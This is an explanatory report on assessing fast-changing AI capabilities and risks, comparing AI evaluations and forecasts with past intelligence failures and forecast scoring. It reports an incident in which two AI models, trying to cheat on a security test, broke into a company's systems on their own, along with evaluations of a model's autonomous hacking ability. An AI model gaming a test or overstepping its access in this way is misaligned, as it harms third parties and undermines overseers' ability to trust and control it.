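# How governments and AI developers assess rapidly changing AI capabilities and risks

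## What is being judged, who judges it, and how a judgement is scored

Assessing AI capabilities and risks means judging what an AI system can do, what its successors will be able to do, and how much harm could result. The systems being assessed are general-purpose AI models, which are programs trained on very large amounts of data. They write text and software, and increasingly carry out long computer tasks by themselves. Developers assess a model before they release it. Governments assess it when they decide whether to regulate it, use it or keep it from others.

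AI capabilities change so quickly that an assessment can be correct when it is made and wrong a few months later. The UK government's AI Security Institute reports in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* that in 2024 the best models could barely complete beginner-level hacking exercises. By April 2026 one model, when told to attack and given initial access, could take over a simulated company network from start to finish, which the Institute thinks would take a person 20 hours.

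### Four questions inside one

"Is this model dangerous?" combines four questions: what the model can do now, what models will be able to do by a given date, what harm could follow, and what anybody should do about it. A correct answer to one does not settle the next, because each requires additional facts.

The model in that simulation was Claude Mythos Preview, which the American developer Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026. It is unusually good at finding vulnerabilities (flaws in software that let an attacker in) and at writing exploits (code that uses those flaws). The AI Security Institute measured the model's present ability but did not estimate the harm it might cause. Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level exercises that no model could complete before April 2025. It finished the 32-step network attack in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average, compared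 with 16 for the next best model. But the simulated network had no defenders, and the model paid no penalty for setting off alarms, so the Institute said it could not tell whether the model would get into a well-defended system.

In *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027*, published in May 2025, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) judged that the most significant development would "highly likely" be AI help in finding and exploiting flaws. That judgement has held up well. The NCSC also judged fully automated, end-to-end advanced attacks "unlikely to 2027" and expected skilled people to remain involved. That judgement now looks doubtful. Epoch AI (2026), a research group that tracks AI progress, describes an incident from July 2026 in which two OpenAI models, trying to cheat on a security test, broke into the systems of the company Hugging Face on their own by chaining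 at least three previously unknown flaws. The incident may not count as an "advanced attack" in the NCSC's sense, and "unlikely" did not mean impossible. Still, the NCSC did better at predicting which skill would matter than at predicting how much AI could do without human help.

Even an exact measurement of how well a model finds software flaws leaves the resulting harm very uncertain, because a flaw helps whoever gets to it first. Anthropic (2026) keeps a public tally of the flaws its models have found in open-source software. By 2 November 2026, the company had reported 5,087 of them to the software's maintainers and knew that 629, about one in eight, had been patched. The other 4,458 were not known to have been patched. Whether they lead to harm depends on whether attackers find the same flaws, whether they can turn them into working exploits (a separate skill, which Epoch AI warns against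 conflating with discovery) and how quickly the owners of affected systems update. The speed of updating may matter most. Axios noted in *Anthropic's Mythos can exploit new flaws in hours* (2026) that most attacks target known flaws that companies have not yet patched, often because a fix needs testing and downtime.

The decision that follows an assessment can also be judged. In June 2026 the US administration ordered Anthropic to keep foreign nationals from using its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic responded by switching them off for all customers. Officials had reason to believe the models' hacking ability was real. *Anthropic’s Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says* (Associated Press, 2026) quoted Senator Mark Warner as saying, on information he attributed to the head of the National Security Agency, that the tool had broken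 into almost all of the government's classified systems within hours. Yet more than 100 security experts and executives asked the government to lift the order, writing that the models were "quite good" at this work but "not uniquely good", and that defenders needed them. Axios had likewise reported that some open-source models already found bugs at a similar level. If the signatories were right, officials judged the models' ability correctly but chose the wrong response because they overestimated how much an adversary would lose by being shut out of one model among several.

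### Who does the judging

Developers' own safety teams see the most, but they work for the company that sells the model. They test it before anyone outside the company has it, and they hold evidence that nobody else can check. When Anthropic published its red team's findings on Mythos Preview (a red team attacks its own side's product to find weaknesses), over 99% of the flaws were still unpatched, so the team withheld the details and outsiders had to take most of the claim on trust.

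Outside evaluators, such as METR, Apollo Research and Epoch AI, test models or track results with whatever access they can get. Government institutes, such as the UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, do similar work with public money and official standing. Intelligence and security agencies, such as the NCSC, assess what hostile states and criminals will do with AI, and can draw on secret sources. Forecasting panels ask experts or practised forecasters for probabilities. The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs such panels, helped produce the capability forecasts in the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), a scientific review written at the request of governments.

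These bodies often seem to disagree when they are answering different questions. A government tester who finds that a model can take over an undefended network does not contradict a forecaster who puts a low probability on a major attack this year.

### From evidence to decision

Assessors all follow roughly the same steps. They collect evidence, interpret it, state a probability or level of confidence, pass the result to someone who can act on it, and revise the judgement when things change. Any one of these steps can fail even if the others go well.

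Collection fails when assessors cannot get access to the evidence. Riehle's *How do we know if an intelligence analytic product is good?* (2025) recounts how, in 1951, Britain's Joint Intelligence Committee reviewed 36 of its own assessments of communist intentions. It found three plainly wrong, all about China, and blamed this largely on a shortage of intercepted communications there. In AI, companies tend to hold the missing evidence. Bengio and colleagues point out that developers know what data they trained on, what safety problems came up and how a model did on internal tests, but publish only part of this information. Some also run internal systems more capable than any on sale.

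Keeping evidence, assumptions and judgements separate helps prevent people from reading more into a result than it supports. US intelligence analysts must do this under *Analytic Standards* (2015), a directive from ODNI, the office that oversees the country's intelligence agencies. It defines assumptions as suppositions that frame or support an argument, and judgements as conclusions based on information, analysis and assumptions. For example, Epoch AI counted around 2,500 serious vulnerabilities published by 21 major software organisations in July 2026, about five times the monthly record before Mythos Preview. This count is evidence for the judgement that AI has made serious flaws far easier to find, but the judgement also depends on the assumption that people were not simply looking harder than before. Epoch AI concedes that closer searching may explain part of the rise. The less likely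 the assumption is to hold, the weaker the judgement the count can support.

An assumption does little harm if it is stated openly. The NCSC stated one in its forecast that critical systems might become more vulnerable by 2027: "Assuming a lag, or no change to cyber security mitigations". Anyone can check later whether defences did lag. ODNI asks analysts to go further and explain how the judgement would change if an assumption proved wrong. The dangerous assumptions are fixed ones, which an assessment relies on but nobody tests against new evidence any longer.

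A judgement is worded too loosely if no outcome could count against it. To prevent this, ODNI ties words to numbers: "unlikely" means 20 to 45%, "likely" 55 to 80%, and "almost certain" 95 to 99%. It treats confidence separately, as a measure of how good the basis for the judgement is. For example, one can be highly confident that a coin has a 50% chance of landing heads. ODNI forbids analysts to put a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence. Even careful forecasters can be too vague. Riehle cites a study by Mandel and Barnes of Canadian government analysts who were right remarkably often, but only 80% of whose forecasts were clear enough to tell whether they had come true.

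A clear and accurate judgement can still have little effect on policy. In October 1990 the US National Intelligence Council forecast that Yugoslavia would dissolve within a year and that severe ethnic conflict would follow. Croatia and Slovenia declared independence the next June and violence followed, but the estimate had little effect on American policy. In Riehle's account, which draws on work by Treverton and Miles, policymakers were busy with the Soviet Union, two senior officials who knew Yugoslavia well did not want to believe the conclusion, and the analysts had not suggested any way to respond.

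Revision fails when people keep relying on a finding after the system it describes has been replaced. In April 2026 Mythos Preview could not complete the AI Security Institute's second simulation, "Cooling Tower", which involves industrial control systems. The Institute cautioned that this did not necessarily show that the model was weak in such settings, because it had got stuck on the ordinary office-network parts. In May the Institute tested a newer version, which solved Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts and the first simulation in 6 of 10 (as quoted in Shah, 2026, *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*). Anyone who had recorded the April failure as a limit on what models could do would have been out of date about a month later.

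### Calibration and the Brier score

According to Riehle, intelligence agencies have judged their own work by whether analysts followed good practice, whether they were right, and whether anyone acted on what they wrote. Good practice is the easiest of these to grade. Each year, reviewers at ODNI score a sample of reports from 0 to 3 on each of its tradecraft standards except accuracy, which they leave out because it is so hard to establish. Abbot Smith, who later directed the CIA's office of estimates, once tried to work out the office's "batting average" and concluded that it could not be done.

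It can be done where forecasters give numbers and the questions have definite answers. Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen: of all the things a well-calibrated forecaster calls 80% likely, about 80% come true. The Brier score measures how far each forecast was from what happened. If *p* is the stated probability and *o* is the outcome, 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, then over *N* forecasts

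Brier score = (1/*N*) × the sum of (*p* − *o*)²

Zero is perfect, 1 is the worst possible, and lower is better.

Suppose three forecasters, Ada, Ben and Cora, answer the same ten questions, such as "Will a model finish this simulation by December?" Ada and Cora agree on which five events are more likely. Ben has no idea and gives every event a 50% chance. Four of the five events that Ada and Cora picked happen, and so does one of the other five.

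| Forecaster | Five likelier events | Five other events | Working | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ada | 80% | 20% | (8 × 0.04 + 2 × 0.64) / 10 | 0.16 |
| Cora | 100% | 0% | (8 × 0 + 2 × 1) / 10 | 0.20 |
| Ben | 50% | 50% | (10 × 0.25) / 10 | 0.25 |

Ada and Ben are both perfectly calibrated. Half of the events Ben called 50% happened, but his forecasts do not separate likely events from unlikely ones, so calibration alone is of little use. Cora is badly calibrated, because she was right only four times in five when she was certain. She still scores better than Ben because she sorted most events correctly, and she scores worse than Ada only because she was overconfident.

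The score also rewards honesty. A forecaster who believes the chance is *q* but states *p* should expect a penalty of *q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*², which simplifies to (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*). Only the first term depends on *p*, and it is smallest when *p* equals *q*, so shifting a forecast towards alarm or reassurance makes the expected score worse.

A single forecast is not enough to test whether a forecaster's probabilities are accurate. As an illustration, treating the NCSC's "unlikely" as 30% gives a score of 0.49 if fully automated advanced attacks arrive within the forecast period and 0.09 if they do not. Neither result would show that 30% was wrong. Testing that takes dozens of comparable forecasts with known outcomes, and forecasters of advanced AI have few. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) lists this gap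 among the field's weaknesses.

Warnings are also hard to score, because people may act on them and prevent what was forecast. Riehle recounts that an Estonian general told his intelligence chief that failure was part of the job, because if the chief warns of war and the mobilisation deters the enemy, the warning will look mistaken. Similarly, a forecast of mass attacks through the flaws that Anthropic reported would score badly if it alarmed maintainers into patching them all.

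A Brier score also does not measure the quality of the decision that follows a forecast. Sarma and colleagues observe that two people can accept the same forecast and reasonably choose differently because they differ in what they value, what they can do and how much risk they will bear.

### The evidence dilemma

People often have to make decisions about AI before a good score is available. Bengio and colleagues call this the "evidence dilemma". Governments that act early, on thin evidence, may entrench measures that do not work or that do harm, while governments that wait for conclusive evidence may leave people exposed. The Mythos case shows both problems. The June order took a tool away from everyone, including defenders. The risk of waiting was also visible, because thousands of reported flaws still had no known fix in November.

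Regulators of medicines or chemicals face a similar choice, but the substance they are studying stays the same while they study it. The best AI systems improve significantly from month to month, while major legislation, as Bengio and colleagues point out, typically takes years to draft, negotiate and implement. Their example is the rules that use the amount of computing power spent on training a model to decide how strictly to treat it. Developers have since found that they can also make a model more capable by letting it use more computing power while it works on an answer. A threshold on training does not count this additional computing power, so it has begun to be a less reliable measure of capability.

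In a slow-moving field, waiting brings better evidence about the same object, but with AI that evidence may describe a model that most people have stopped using. Acting early has a similar problem, because an early rule goes out of date as fast as an early finding. Some developers and governments try to get round this by setting capability thresholds in advance. These are levels of ability at which stronger safeguards or a new decision become due. Someone still has to judge, from tests like the Institute's, whether a given model has reached a threshold.

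## What past intelligence failures show about fixed assumptions

Few judgements about AI are old enough to show the effects of holding an assumption fixed for several years. Military intelligence has a much longer record, and after the worst failures governments have opened files and questioned the people involved. In 1973 Israeli analysts dismissed an attack that was coming. In 2002 American analysts believed in Iraqi weapons that did not exist. In the late 1940s the CIA expected the first Soviet atomic bomb years later than it came. In each case the assumption was reasonable when the analysts adopted it.

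### Israel and "the Concept", 1973

On 6 October 1973, the Jewish fast day of Yom Kippur, Egypt and Syria attacked Israel, which had not mobilised its reserves in time. Israel had the military advantage within three weeks, but more than 2,600 of its soldiers died. Its military intelligence directorate, Aman, had judged war unlikely because of a theory that Israelis later called "the Concept".

Konstantinos Nizamis, a retired Greek air force intelligence analyst, sets out the two premises behind the assessment by Aman, Israel's military intelligence directorate, in Small Wars Journal's *The Negative and the Print* (2026). Egypt would not go to war until it could counter the Israeli air force and strike deep inside Israel, and Syria would not go to war without Egypt. *The Victims of Success* (Gokarn, 2025) recounts that, in practice, this meant Egypt would wait for long-range fighter-bombers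 to hit Israeli air bases and Scud missiles to deter raids on its own territory. Aman judged that Egypt still lacked what it needed, so it could rule out an Egyptian attack and therefore a Syrian one. The whole assessment thus depended on the first premise.

That premise came from good sources and had fitted events for several years. It stopped being true during 1972, when the Egyptian president, Anwar Sadat, decided on a smaller war he could fight with the weapons he had. His army would cross into Sinai and hold a limited area, protected by improved air defences. According to Brookings' *The fog of certainty* (2017), Sadat thought holding territory for only a few days should be enough to make the superpowers step in and force negotiations. Aman kept watching for the aircraft, although Sadat was no longer waiting for them. Zvi Zamir, who headed Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service,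 later claimed he had passed on information about the new strategy. Eli Ze'ira, who headed Aman, denied it.

Even without that information, Aman had many warning signs. King Hussein of Jordan warned Israel's prime minister, Golda Meir, several weeks before the war. Egyptian and Syrian forces massed near the borders, and Aman attributed the Egyptian movements to an exercise. Egyptian soldiers had permission to break the Ramadan fast. On the night of 4 October, Aman intercepted messages showing that the families of Soviet advisers were leaving Syria. This troubled Ze'ira because he had no clear explanation for it, but he did not give up the Concept. The next night Ashraf Marwan, a prized Egyptian source, met Zamir in London and warned him of the attack. Israel's leaders started to prepare for war, but Aman's research department was still defending the Concept a few hours before the fighting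 began.

The Agranat Commission, the state inquiry that followed, traced the failure to Aman's adherence to the Concept. David Elazar, the chief of staff, lost his post because of its report, which also called for the removal of Ze'ira and several of his officers. The commission wanted to end Aman's monopoly on national assessments by strengthening the analysts at Mossad and the foreign ministry, reasoning that other people might have read the same evidence differently.

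### The missing Iraqi weapons, 2002

The American error over Iraq ran in the opposite direction. In an October 2002 National Intelligence Estimate, their most authoritative kind of joint assessment, the US intelligence agencies judged that Iraq "has continued its weapons of mass destruction (WMD) programs" (quoted in Langan Riekhof and Lin, *Anticipating and Navigating Strategic Technological Surprise*, 2026). Relying on such assessments, the government asserted that Saddam Hussein had restarted his nuclear weapons programme, possessed biological weapons and was making chemical ones. After the invasion, nobody could confirm any of these claims. The WMD Commission's *Report to the President of the United States* (2005) concluded that the agencies had been "dead wrong" in almost all their pre-war judgements about these weapons.

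The agencies had reasons to think Saddam had such weapons. Langan Riekhof and Lin list his earlier use of them, his record of deception and his repeated obstruction of United Nations inspectors. But these were facts about his past conduct. The agencies had to assume that they indicated what he possessed in 2002, and had little evidence to check that assumption.

The agencies even admitted this in their estimate, as quoted in The Vindicator's *U.S. was 'dead wrong'*: "We lack specific information on many key aspects of Iraq's WMD". Such a caveat is of little use if the main conclusion stays as confident as before. According to the WMD Commission, one of the principal causes of the failure was that the agencies had not made clear how much of their analysis rested on assumptions.

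The assumption also affected which evidence the agencies looked for. Gokarn quotes the political scientist Richard Betts, who says intelligence collectors were told to seek information about Iraq's "progress toward obtaining WMD". Nobody asked them to find out whether Iraq was trying to obtain such weapons at all. The Commission found that the president's daily briefings then overstated the evidence that Iraq was rebuilding its WMD programmes. The briefings used attention-grabbing headlines and repeated questionable data, which can easily lead readers to mistake one doubtful report for several.

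### The first Soviet bomb, 1949

In October 1946 American analysts first estimated when the Soviet Union would have an atomic bomb, giving a range of 1950 to 1953. The CIA's *Estimate of the Status of the Russian Atomic Energy Project* (1948), a memorandum sent to President Truman that July, gave mid-1950 as the earliest date at which a bomb was "remotely possible" and mid-1953 as the most probable date. According to Steury (2005), in *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb*, the analysts last repeated this projection on 24 August 1949, five days before the Soviet Union tested its first bomb.

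The test came about ten months before the earliest date in the memorandum and almost four years before the likeliest. *National Security Archive Publishes New Documents on the First Soviet Nuclear Test* (Burr, 2019) gives the gap as one to four years, which is about right. Langan Riekhof and Lin cite the memorandum for a gap of "at least five years", but its dates do not support that figure. The vaguer estimate made in 1946 had missed by only four months, so the projections had become, as Steury puts it, "more precise but less accurate".

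The analysts' main error concerned uranium. The United States had a near-monopoly of high-grade ore, with a uranium content of 50% or more, while the Soviet Union often had to make do with 1 or 2%. Western governments also restricted exports of processing equipment. The analysts concluded that a lack of uranium would hold the Soviet programme back, and they took their figures for Soviet reserves from pre-war geological surveys. By 1946 the Soviet Union was in fact mining usable deposits in the Urals that Western intelligence had no direct evidence of. (Langan Riekhof and Lin describe a comparable shock in 2025, when the Chinese developer DeepSeek upset the American assumption that China could not produce competitive AI at scale.)

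Indirect evidence of the uranium did reach the CIA. From December 1946, a chemical engineer reported that a plant at Bitterfeld, in the Soviet zone of Germany, was making very pure metallic calcium and sending it to the Soviet Union. By January it was shipping 30 tons a month, when the United States made 3 to 5 tons a year. Calcium of that purity had no plausible use except to produce uranium metal, and the quantity implied up to 60 tons of uranium a month. In a report of June 1947, the analysts acknowledged that the calcium pointed to two large plutonium reactors. They then set this aside because the known Soviet reserves could not support a project of that size, although the calcium was a good reason to doubt their assumption about the reserves.

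A year later, in its July 1948 memorandum, the CIA admitted that earlier estimates of Soviet uranium had been too low. It therefore raised its forecast of how many bombs the Soviet Union could build by 1955, to at most 20 if the first came in 1953 and 50 if it came in 1950. But it still thought 1953 was the most probable date for the first bomb, even though the supposed uranium shortage had been a main reason for expecting it so late.

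### How contrary evidence loses its force

In 1973 Aman explained away one sign after another, and a simple calculation shows what that can cost. Suppose an analyst gives a 1% chance to an unexpected hypothesis, such as an Egyptian attack. Three signs then appear, each five times likelier if an attack is coming than if it is not. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability when new evidence comes in, works like this:

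new odds = old odds × (chance of the sign if the hypothesis is true ÷ chance of the sign if it is false)

A 1% chance means odds of 1 to 99. Each sign multiplies the odds by five, so three signs raise them to 125 to 99, a probability of about 56%. But if the analyst finds an innocent explanation for each sign and returns to 1% before considering the next, the odds never exceed 5 to 99, or about 5%.

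| Signs seen | Weighed together | Each explained away before the next |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 1% |
| 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 2 | 20% | 5% |
| 3 | 56% | 5% |

Each innocent explanation may be sensible, and when there is only one sign, it will be right about 19 times in 20. The analyst's mistake is to reset the estimate to 1% after each sign, which means accepting three separate coincidences without asking how likely they are together.

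The 56% figure assumes that the signs are independent. Massed troops and a suspended fast could both come from one large exercise, in which case they are little more evidence than a single sign. The departure of the Soviet families was harder to explain as part of an exercise, which may be why it bothered Ze'ira. Likewise, five copies of one report on Iraq should not change anyone's estimate more than one copy would.

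The result also depends on the starting probability. If an analyst starts at 0.1% instead of 1%, the same three signs raise the chance of an attack only to 11%, and an analyst who starts at zero will stay there whatever the evidence. Each quiet year in which the Concept seemed to hold gave Aman some reason to lower its starting probability.

Overestimates can persist in the same way. Suppose an analyst is 95% sure that a country has hidden weapons, and three independent searches find nothing. If an empty search is twice as likely when there are no weapons as when there are, the analyst's confidence should fall to about 70% after all three. An analyst who blames each empty search on good hiding, and returns to 95% before the next, never drops below 90%.

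Richards Heuer, who wrote *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis*, gave a psychological explanation for this. As Nizamis summarises his view, an analyst's mental model determines which information the analyst notices, how they organise it and what it seems to mean. The model therefore affects the factor of five itself. Someone already convinced that Egypt is holding an exercise will see a build-up of troops as what an exercise would look like, and give it a factor close to one.

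### Other causes of failure

Mirror imaging means assuming that an adversary thinks as the analyst does. Israeli analysts expected any Arab attack to fail, and assumed that Arab leaders could see this at least as clearly. But Sadat was thinking about the negotiations that would follow a war. CIA analysts made a similar mistake when, knowing little about the Soviet bomb programme, they used the American one as a timetable. Steury points out that this ignored what the Soviets gained from published American accounts of the work, espionage, captured German scientists and the knowledge that a bomb could work.

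Anchoring means staying too close to a first figure. The 1946 estimate called such projections "at best educated guesswork". Over the next three years, analysts learned about the calcium, the German scientists and the larger ore reserves, but they never moved the earliest date to before 1950.

When analysts conform to a shared view, their agreement can look like confirmation even if the view is wrong. The intelligence arms of the State, Army and Air Force departments all concurred in the July 1948 memorandum, as did the Atomic Energy Commission. British analysts forecast a Soviet bomb by January 1951, and they too relied mainly on the supposed shortage of uranium. According to *Intelligence and the "Unknown Unknown"* (Bar, 2025), American intelligence in 1973 accepted the Israeli view that the troop movements were an exercise and then repeated it to Israel, reinforcing the Israelis' belief.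 This is a problem for the Agranat Commission's remedy, because a second team of analysts adds little if it borrows the first team's premise. That is one reason some agencies appoint devil's advocates to argue against the prevailing view.

Deception works best when it fits what the victim already believes. Egypt and Syria disguised their preparations for war, and Aman was ready to believe they were an exercise. A reputation for deception can also mislead people long afterwards. Saddam had a history of concealment, so analysts could readily explain any lack of evidence as more concealment. But analysts can mislead themselves even when nobody is deceiving them. Steury rejects the suggestion by Pavel Sudoplatov, a former Soviet spymaster, that a deception programme had misled the CIA about uranium, because the old geological surveys were enough to mislead it.

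False alarms make people slower to respond to the next warning. In April 1973 Israel mobilised for an attack that did not come. Nizamis writes that the mobilisation cost millions, embarrassed the government and damaged the credibility of later warnings, which made it very hard to contemplate mobilising again within months. The false alarm probably also made the Concept look sounder than it was.

Sometimes nobody sees all the evidence because the people who hold it do not share it. Before the attacks of 11 September 2001, several parts of the US government each had some evidence of the plot, including the arrest of a man who was taking flying lessons. Langan Riekhof and Lin blame legal and cultural barriers within and between the intelligence agencies and domestic law enforcement. In the example above, if three agencies each held one sign, each would stop at 5%, even if their analysts reasoned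 perfectly.

A warning can also reach the right people and have no effect. Gomez (2025), in *What We Mean When We Call Something an Intelligence Failure*, cites reports that Israel's leaders had Hamas's battle plan more than a year before the attack of 7 October 2023. Months before the attack, military leaders dismissed as "fantasies" assessments that Hamas was training for a large assault. Gomez objects to calling such cases intelligence failures, since policymakers are free to disregard what analysts tell them. His point about blame is fair, but the leaders were themselves assuming that the barrier around Gaza ruled out an invasion, and the reports of training gave them a reason to recheck that assumption.

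### Rival explanations

Fixed assumptions may be a symptom of complacency after success, as Gokarn argues in a student paper comparing three Israeli cases. Confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes, does not explain why Israelis held this particular belief so firmly. Gokarn attributes their confidence to a run of successes, above all the quick victory of 1967.

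In the months before that war, Aharon Yariv, then head of Israeli military intelligence, believed that Egypt was too entangled in Yemen's civil war to attack and that its build-up was only meant to deter Israel. According to the Brookings commentary, he kept an alternative in mind and changed his assessment a few days before the war. His example shows that analysts can revise a firm assumption in time, though nobody can know whether his new view was correct, because Israel struck first.

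Complacency is a poor explanation for the Iraq failure, because American agencies erred towards alarm the year after 11 September, one of their worst failures. Nizamis argues that Israel has seen the same reversal over a longer period. In his account, Israelis learned from the trauma of 1973 never again to disregard a major threat, and this grew into a new fixed belief that Iran was an imminent danger to their existence. He blames that belief for mistaken predictions made before the American and Israeli strikes of February 2026, such as that the Iranian regime would collapse rapidly. He calls his findings on 2026 provisional, and a causal chain across five decades is hard to prove. Still, it seems plausible that people become too relaxed about a threat after a success and too alarmed after a failure, and in both cases they can stop testing their beliefs.

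Political pressure is another possible explanation for the flawed Iraq estimates. Rovner (2012) attributes them to a complete collapse in relations between intelligence agencies and policymakers, and to pressure on the agencies before the war. The WMD Commission found no sign that the agencies had distorted the evidence, and reported that they believed what they told the president. However, the Commission had no authority to examine how policymakers used the intelligence, so its finding does not settle whether pressure affected the estimates. Analysts can also believe what they report and still feel pressure to sound certain.

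Neglect may partly explain why assumptions about the Soviet bomb persisted. Steury notes that the CIA office responsible wrote about 80 estimates between 1946 and 1949 and devoted none of them to Soviet atomic energy. The office was busy with Berlin and the Italian elections, so it had few occasions to recheck what it assumed about the bomb.

Betts made a more general objection in a 1978 article, arguing that some intelligence failures are inevitable, however well an agency organises itself. The evidence before a surprise is usually ambiguous, and measures against one kind of error tend to produce more of another. For example, an agency that lowers its threshold for warning will miss fewer attacks but raise more false alarms, and leaders will then stop listening to its warnings.

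Extending the earlier example shows the trade-off. Suppose that 10 out of 1,000 crises end in an attack. Each of the three signs appears in half of the crises that end in an attack and in a tenth of those that do not, so each sign is again five times as likely before an attack.

| Rule for issuing a warning | Attacks caught, out of 10 | False alarms, out of 990 |
|---|---|---|
| At least one sign | 8.75 | 268 |
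| At least two signs | 5 | 28 |
| All three signs | 1.25 | 1 |

The analysts behind these figures reason correctly, but under every rule they still miss attacks, raise false alarms or do both. Only better evidence would improve all the figures at once. Roberta Wohlstetter had reached a similar conclusion in her study of the Japanese attack on Pearl Harbor. Gomez quotes her advice: "We have to accept the fact of uncertainty and learn to live with it."

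Waiting for a third sign is a choice about risk, but Betts's argument does not excuse the mistake of forgetting the first two. The rejection of the Bitterfeld calcium appears to be such a mistake, since the analysts had correctly worked out what it implied. The Iraq case is less clear. *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (Friedman, 2025) cites the political scientist Robert Jervis's work on Iraq to make the point that a judgement can turn out wrong without having been unreasonable. Given Saddam's record, a careful analyst in 2002 might have thought that he probably had some weapons, though with much less confidence.

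### The record of ordinary forecasts

All these cases are famous because they went badly. Inquiries seldom investigate assumptions that held, so their reports show analysts explaining away true signs but not the far more numerous false ones. Hindsight also makes the true signs stand out. *Measuring the Forecast Accuracy of Intelligence Products*, a paper from the research organisation MITRE, warns that experts who learn only from critical reviews often draw lessons that measurement shows to be wrong. Even the CIA office that missed the Soviet bomb was right throughout those years on the larger question of whether the Soviet Union was likely to attack the West, which its analysts judged unlikely.

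A fairer test includes every forecast that an office makes. *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence* (Mandel and Barnes, 2014) examined 1,514 forecasts from 15 Canadian government analysts who covered the Middle East and Africa between 2005 and 2011. The analysts had given numerical probabilities in internal versions of their reports, and outside experts judged whether the events had happened. In 94% of cases, the analysts had put the probability above 50% for an event that happened or below 50% for one that did not.

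The average Brier score was 0.074. Someone who knew how often the events happened overall, and gave that same figure every time, would have scored 0.240. Mandel and Barnes split the analysts' score into parts:

0.074 = 0.240 − 0.182 + 0.016

The analysts gained 0.182 by telling likely events from unlikely ones and lost 0.016 through poor calibration. Dividing 0.182 by 0.240 shows that their forecasts explained 76% of the variation in outcomes, compared with about 20% for the best political experts in an earlier study by the psychologist Philip Tetlock.

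The Canadian analysts' main fault was underconfidence. Mandel and Barnes found that they could correct most of the miscalibration by making the forecasts more extreme, for example by changing 75% to 90%. The analysts were most underconfident on hard questions and on those that mattered most to policymakers, whereas the 1973 and Iraq cases would lead one to expect nearly the opposite.

The results are limited because Mandel and Barnes left out forecasts with ambiguous outcomes and those worded too vaguely to carry a number. When they assigned intermediate values to the ambiguous outcomes, the score worsened only to 0.090, and when they counted the vague forecasts as 50%, it worsened to 0.097. In *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence*, Mandel and Barnes (2017) examined a larger set of 3,622 forecasts and found no support for the idea that the analysts did well mainly because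 their topics were easy.

Other officials do much worse. Friedman collected 63,130 judgements from 1,894 military and civilian officials, mostly defence college students, from more than forty NATO allies and partners. Statements they called 90% likely to be true were true only 58% of the time. They were especially prone to believing things that were false. But these were quick survey answers, while managers and often colleagues reviewed the Canadian forecasts before anyone outside saw them. That review may explain part of the difference. Expertise may too, since the Canadians were writing about regions they knew well. Friedman also reports Nicholas Miller's study of 199 judgements about nuclear proliferation in US National Intelligence Estimates. The judgements were quite overconfident at first but improved over time, so the early miss on the Soviet bomb may not be typical of later work.

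An office can forecast well on average and still hold a fixed assumption about the one event that matters most. Suppose an analyst gives war a 1% chance in each of 100 six-month periods, and war breaks out in one of them. The analyst is perfectly calibrated and has a Brier score of about 0.01, far better than the Canadians', but has given no useful warning of the war.

Agencies can't find out how often firm assumptions fail unless they also record the ones that hold. But most intelligence organisations do not track the accuracy of their forecasts, according to *Tracking accuracy of strategic intelligence forecasts* (Mandel and Irwin, 2021).

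## Forecasts and expert surveys compared with what AI then did

People who forecast AI, unlike most intelligence agencies, have often published numerical predictions with dates, and enough of those dates have passed to check the predictions. Most of the predictions underestimated AI. But the same forecasters overestimated other technologies, and some people who expected the fastest AI progress were also wrong.

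### The 2022 tournament

From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 169 people forecast threats to humanity from AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. According to *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, 80 of them were superforecasters, who had forecast accurately in earlier contests, and 89 were experts. The institute rewarded participants for accuracy and for arguments that made others more accurate. Participants stopped updating their forecasts on 31 October, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

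*Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that 38 of 172 questions had known answers by mid-2025. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities each group had assigned to four AI results that later occurred. The last two columns below apply the Brier formula to those probabilities, with the outcome set to 1 because all four results occurred.

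| AI result | Superforecasters | Experts | Superforecasters' penalty | Experts' penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% | 0.82 | 0.62 |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% | 0.86 | 0.56 |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% | 0.64 | 0.32 |
| Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad | 2.3% | 8.6% | 0.95 | 0.84 |
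| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% | 0.82 | 0.58 |

AI systems reached the gold-medal standard at the Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school students, in July 2025. The superforecasters' forecast of 2.3% therefore receives a penalty of (0.023 − 1)² = 0.95, close to the maximum of 1, and the experts' 8.6% receives (0.086 − 1)² = 0.84. A forecast of 50% would have received 0.25. If no system had won gold, the penalty would have been 0.0005 for the superforecasters and 0.007 for the experts, a slightly better score for the superforecasters.

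The Olympiad result alone is weak evidence of poor forecasting, but the four results together are much stronger evidence. Still, it is fairer to count them as one large mistake than as four, because they all depended on how quickly the same kind of model improved, and anyone who underestimated that would have missed on every question. Multiplying the probabilities gives about 1 in 32,000 for the superforecasters and 1 in 500 for the experts, but this would be valid only if the results were independent.

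Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, because the experts' advantage on AI did not extend to the other subjects. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 10,000 tonnes that year. The superforecasters' median forecast was 32 times that amount, and the experts' was 60 times. The experts expected more progress than the superforecasters in both AI and green technology, so their forecasts were more accurate on AI but less accurate on green technology.

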